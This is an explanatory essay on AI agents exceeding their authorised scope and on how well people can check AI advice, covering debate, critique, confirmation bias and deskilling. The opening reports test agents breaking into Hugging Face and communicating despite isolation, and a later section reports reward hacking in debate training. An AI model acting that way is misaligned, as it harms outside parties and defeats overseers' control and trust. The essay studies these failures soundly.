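AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can also do things nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

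METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated independently and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

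If METR is right, the main fault was in the goal, because the score was an incomplete objective. But OpenAI also failed to contain the agents, and their conduct alone doesn't show whether they misunderstood the limits of the test or disregarded them.

OpenAI later shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The decision came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The problem had therefore persisted in a later model, but this time the company acted on the warning instead of overriding its testers, as it had in April 2025.

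These events show that an instruction or a supposed barrier is not enough to keep a capable system to its task, which matters to anyone who plans to give one access to a bank account or a hospital's records. We can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary assistant exceeds its instructions, because the agents in July were taking a test that called for hacking, which a travel assistant isn't asked to do.

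### Whether greater capability has helped

Some of these failures have become less common. OpenAI reported in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that the model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In a sample of real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are the company's own measurements, and a model can do well on such a test while flattering people in ways the test doesn't detect. Still, a fall of that size in real conversations is encouraging.

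People can also benefit from an AI system that disagrees with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence specific to their reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had told the model to change people's minds, so the study shows that an LLM can weaken false beliefs when told to, but not that it does so by default.

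The improvements came from changing what developers trained or instructed the system to do. The cost algorithm became fairer when its target included health, even though its prediction method was no better. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the failed launch, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o after the company began to measure sycophancy and train against it. GPT-5 was also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effects of capability and the new training.

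In the cases here, capability alone did not ensure that AI served people well. The models in the medical study had far more knowledge than the people who consulted them, but those people did no better than the control group. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were among the most capable of their time, and they needed that skill to do it. A more capable LLM could be better at detecting when a patient has left something out, which would fix one of the faults that Bean and colleagues found, but also at predicting what the patient would like to hear.

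Developers can find out which of these happens only by watching people use the system. Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before releasing them to the public, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do. The trials would have to measure whether people made better choices, not just whether they liked the system, as users did when OpenAI tested its April 2025 update.

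## Whether people can check AI advice and keep their own skill

People can protect themselves from a flattering or mistaken adviser if they notice when its advice is wrong. But they usually ask about things they can't work out themselves, and someone who couldn't have produced an answer may be unable to judge it. A patient who doesn't know what is causing her rash may find a wrong explanation as convincing as the right one.

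### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people would take a long time to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they could confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The same goes for formal proofs, which software can check.

People can also check short-term forecasts with little effort, though only after the outcomes are known and only across many of them. They can then rely on a forecaster's record on similar questions without understanding the method.

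Advice about strategy is harder to check. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to move production abroad. The results may take ten years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened if the company had stayed. A manager can check parts of the advice, such as the wages and shipping costs it assumes, but not whether the system gave them the right weight. With moral advice, such as whether to report a brother's crime, no later event will show which answer was right. The person can only check the facts, look for contradictions and consider whether the reasons are good.

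People also have to decide whether a check is worth the trouble. Suppose that an AI system is right 90% of the time, that each wrong answer costs its user £100, and that a check catches 80% of wrong answers in time to avoid the cost. The check saves an average of

0.1 × 0.8 × £100 = £8

If the user can catch only 20% of the errors, a check saves £2. If the system improves until it is right 99% of the time, even the better check saves only 80p. People therefore have good reason to check less as AI improves, so they get less practice at it.

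### Wrong by design

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested what people do with bad advice that they can't easily check. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an LLM that the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

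In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The later experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded those participants of these terms before every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

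| | Said "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. They were also much more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence, averaging 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it when no money was at stake.

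Money made people ask for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and get more answers right, but it did not restore their willingness to say "I don't know". At the rates in the table, an average participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, and the results were similar.

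The fall in accuracy isn't evidence about ordinary advice, because the researchers built it into the experiment. If the LLM had been right 90% of the time, people who followed it would have done far better than the 28% they got right alone, and saying "I don't know" less often would have been sensible. Participants had probably learned from using other AI systems that the answers are usually right, and they were given no sign in the experiment that these were not. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

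The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people had learned nothing about how reliable the adviser was. But every experiment used the same six questions, and the stakes were tiny, so a doctor with a patient's life at risk might be more careful.

### Catching an AI system's mistakes

Real AI advice includes both right and wrong answers, and a person who checks it improves on it only by correcting the wrong ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people do this. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot had lied or whether a robot's plan was dangerous. Three people judged each question under each condition, and the study used their most common answer as the group's answer.

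Without help, these groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

The researchers then gave people AI help. In one version, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table converts the study's percentages into right answers per 1,000 questions.

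| | Of the 653 Sonnet got right | Of the 347 Sonnet got wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

An organisation that employed these people to catch Sonnet's mistakes would have lost nearly half of what they contributed. It would miss this loss if it looked only at the totals, because the help barely changed them.

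In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and left the uncertain parts to people. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

The study can't prove that the help caused the fall, because the researchers collected each condition separately and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. For that set, Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it advised people.

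*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder result for 122 questions on which an AI system was unsure of its answer. Help from the AI raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5 points when it was wrong. The 5-point gain could be chance, so the study does not clearly show that the help made people better or worse at catching errors.

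The kind of help an AI gives seems to affect whether people trust it appropriately. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display for reviewing AI agents' work that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

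An organisation could also leave people unassisted and choose between their answer and the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing, across 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever was more accurate, the people or the AI. People can correct many of an AI system's errors, but this is of little use without a way to tell which answers need correcting.

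### Debate and critique

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may still be able to assess one objection to it. Suppose an AI system gives a 50-step argument and step 31 is wrong. Checking every step might take a day, but a second AI system that points to step 31 reduces the work to a few minutes. If the second system falsely accuses a sound step, the judge can find that out just as quickly. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right.

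Debate works only if the judge can check the disputed step and the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. The second condition depends on the judge's biases as well as the debaters' skill.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate about little-known scientific and technological developments in experiments with 507 people. In the basic version, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

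The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Random guesses would be right half the time, so people who had been guessing could have improved on 41.3% just by guessing again. The percentages also imply about 92 people, too few to be confident that they did better than chance after the debate. Combining several people's votes, with more weight on confident ones, worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The comparison with a single adviser is also somewhat unfair to advisers, since a real one would not argue for a falsehood half the time.

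When AI systems were the judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had weaker AI judges assess stronger systems' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to count its objections as evidence without checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the same two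 conditions plausibly apply to people. A patient gains little from a second opinion if it is no more reliable than her own, or if she counts it for or against a treatment without examining the reasons.

Debate may also help developers train AI. If a weaker AI system scores a stronger one's answers, the stronger one can learn to persuade the scorer instead of being right, much as chatbots learned to flatter users. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with this kind of scoring. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its scores kept rising. When they also trained it to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

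In early runs, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the scorer favoured long criticisms. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real error clearly. They could see the problem because mathematics has correct answers to compare with. Developers who used debate to train a system on strategy or moral advice might not notice that the critic was winning by exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

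### Looking for reasons to agree

Debate works best if the judge starts with an open mind, but people usually know which answer the AI system would give and that the system is normally right. They may then look for evidence that supports its answer and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 75% of the questions correctly, across law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed the questions with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its original answers.

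Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both possible answers. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Some participants caught errors by asking the same question in different ways until the model contradicted itself. That may not work on a more capable system, which could give the same wrong answer every time.

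The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

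These were laypeople checking older models' answers to specialist questions. A lawyer would probably have caught more of the legal errors, which is a reason for experts to keep their skills.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think a machine will run it better than people, but they leave an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. The operator then gets less and less practice at running the process by hand. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than before. People are also bad at watching for rare faults, because they can't keep their attention for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual work or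 practice on simulators.

The best-known evidence that using AI can erode doctors' skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find adenomas, or precancerous growths. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Sánchez cites this study in his review as the evidence on lost skill, but concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

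The doctors may have come to rely on the software to highlight suspicious spots. But the study was observational and compared two periods, without a group of doctors who never used AI. The patients could have differed between the periods in ways the researchers did not measure, or the doctors could have been busier in the second. The study also covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the decline would continue, stop or reverse with practice.

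Even if the software did cause the decline, it could still be worth using. Suppose that it adds 9 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, roughly the smaller of the gains in the two randomised trials of such software, and that doctors do 6 points worse when it is off. If it is on for a fraction *s* of examinations, the overall effect is

9*s* − 6(1 − *s*) = 15*s* − 6

which is a gain whenever the software is on for more than 40% of examinations. The loss of skill matters more if the software often breaks down, if doctors move to hospitals without it, or if they need the same skill to notice what it misses.

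Stronger evidence that AI can replace practice comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, although its users did not clearly do better than the students without AI.

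### Learning from a stronger player

Professional Go players made significantly better moves after AI overtook the best human players in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. After 2016, players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novel moves.

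This is also a comparison of two periods, and because a program graded the moves, players could score better just by memorising the openings it rates highest. Still, programs of this kind beat every human player, so the moves they rate highly are very probably good.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from a machine. Players can study a program's choice, try alternatives and immediately see how it would reply. They then have to play in tournaments without it, so they have a strong reason to understand its moves. By contrast, a doctor who uses software in every examination never has to work without it, and she may not find out which of its suggestions were wrong.

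People learn from AI, then, when they try the problem themselves, find out where they went wrong and later have to manage without help. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could skip trying the problem by asking for the answer. Breast-screening software that gives its warning only after a radiologist has judged the scan still requires her to try first, but nobody has shown that this preserves her skill.

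Feedback can teach people about the AI system as well as about the task. This may be why, in Berger and Herzog's reanalysis, explanations were associated with better results only when people also got feedback. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). Knowing when to trust an AI system is a valuable skill, but a radiologist could become very good at it while getting worse at reading scans without her software.

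An employer can test staff without AI from time to time to find out whether they are losing skill, as airlines test pilots in simulators. It would have to compare trainees with people who trained without AI, because a trainee who has always had AI may never acquire the skill, and her own results would then show no decline.
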